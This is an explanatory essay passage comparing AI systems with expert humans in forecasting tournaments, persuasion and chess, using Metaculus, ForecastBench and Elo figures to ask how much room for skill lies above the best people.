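Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared teams of people and programs since 2024. It takes ten professional forecasters with strong records and the ten best AI forecasters, or bots, and combines each team's predictions. Its head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

using the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. If the professionals said 70 percent and the bots 57, the bots score about −20.

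The bots were about that far behind on average in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they were 1.25 points behind, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, though the data were consistent with anything from almost 5 points behind to more than 2 ahead. Wilson (2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A gap of that size corresponds to the bots giving an event 69.8 percent when the professionals gave it 70.

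This is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94 percent of the time. But either team could also be ahead by about six points, so the result doesn't prove they are equal. Individually, people still did slightly better. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

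Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. They held five of the top ten places when de Neufville wrote about it in August 2026, and AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second in September. No AI had won before. De Neufville considers such contests more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head competitions. Entrants also don't all answer the same questions, and *AI Forecasting in 2026* shows how much this can affect a ranking. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 people, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Bots have an advantage because they don't skip questions out of boredom, though answering consistently is also a useful quality in a forecaster.

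A third comparison gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

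So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held up. Machines have caught up with teams of trained people but haven't clearly passed them. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, gives some reason to think there is little room for improvement. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, it found that none of 527 forecasters demonstrably beat the market price they were shown, and 442 did worse. If prices already reflect nearly everything that anyone can know, a superintelligence couldn't improve on them much.

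But machines on their way past us would also match us for a while. The bots gained almost 20 points on people in a year, and two close seasons are too few to tell whether they have stopped gaining. De Neufville thinks they can still improve easily, since they sometimes can't open web pages that people can read.

Trading profits can also be evidence that it is possible to forecast better than the market. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a forecasting company founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. Someone making fair bets would have at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this. But if hundreds of thousands of people bet aggressively, a few of them will get that lucky, and they are the ones we hear about. Steady profits from many systems over several years would be much better evidence.

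These contests also cover only part of forecasting. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this ability carries over to other kinds of questions. One example is how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Questions like this are harder to score because only one of the possible election results happens.

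### Persuasion and chess

The evidence on persuasion counts against the idea that trained people are close to the highest possible level of skill. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

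Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, whereas somebody who gives to a good cause may be glad of it afterwards. People presumably resist harder when they have more to lose, so the limit on persuasion may be lower in those cases. But if professional fundraising canvassers can be outdone by a factor of nearly three, long practice at a job is poor evidence that nobody could do it much better.

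Chess is the clearest case of a task with a lot of room above us. Players' ratings are calculated so that someone rated d points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any person has had. The best engines are rated at about 3,600. A gap of 700 points would give Carlsen at his best fewer than two points in a hundred games, which is about what a strong club player could expect against Carlsen. The comparison is approximate, because engines get their ratings mostly by playing each other.

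Chess seems to have a ceiling on skill. The top engines draw so many games from the normal starting position that organisers make them begin from unbalanced ones. But the ceiling is much higher than the level of the best human players, and a century of serious competition between people hadn't shown how much higher.

Tasks seem to differ mainly in what stops people from doing better.

| Task | What limits people | Room above the best people |
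|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | The game itself | None |
| Predicting a fair coin | Chance | None |
| Forecasting politics | Chance and missing information | Little so far, compared with teams |
| Persuasion | Other people's views and interests, and skill | A lot for donations, unknown for acts against someone's interests |
| Laboratory science | Slow experiments, and skill | Unknown |
| Chess and Go | How much a person can calculate | A lot |
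| Proving theorems | The time and ideas needed to find a proof | Apparently a lot |

People fall furthest short of the best possible performance when the answer follows from what they already know but is too hard to work out. They do relatively well when the answer depends on information that nobody has. A machine could therefore be far better than any person at mathematics but only a little better than a good political forecaster at predicting who will win an election.

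A limit on forecasting accuracy doesn't rule out superintelligence, which has to far exceed people in practically every field, because few fields consist only of forecasting. A finance minister has to think of a tax, draft it and get it through parliament, as well as predict what it will do. A machine that was no better at the predictions could still be much better at the rest of the job, and it could make a thousand predictions in the time a team of professionals takes to discuss one.
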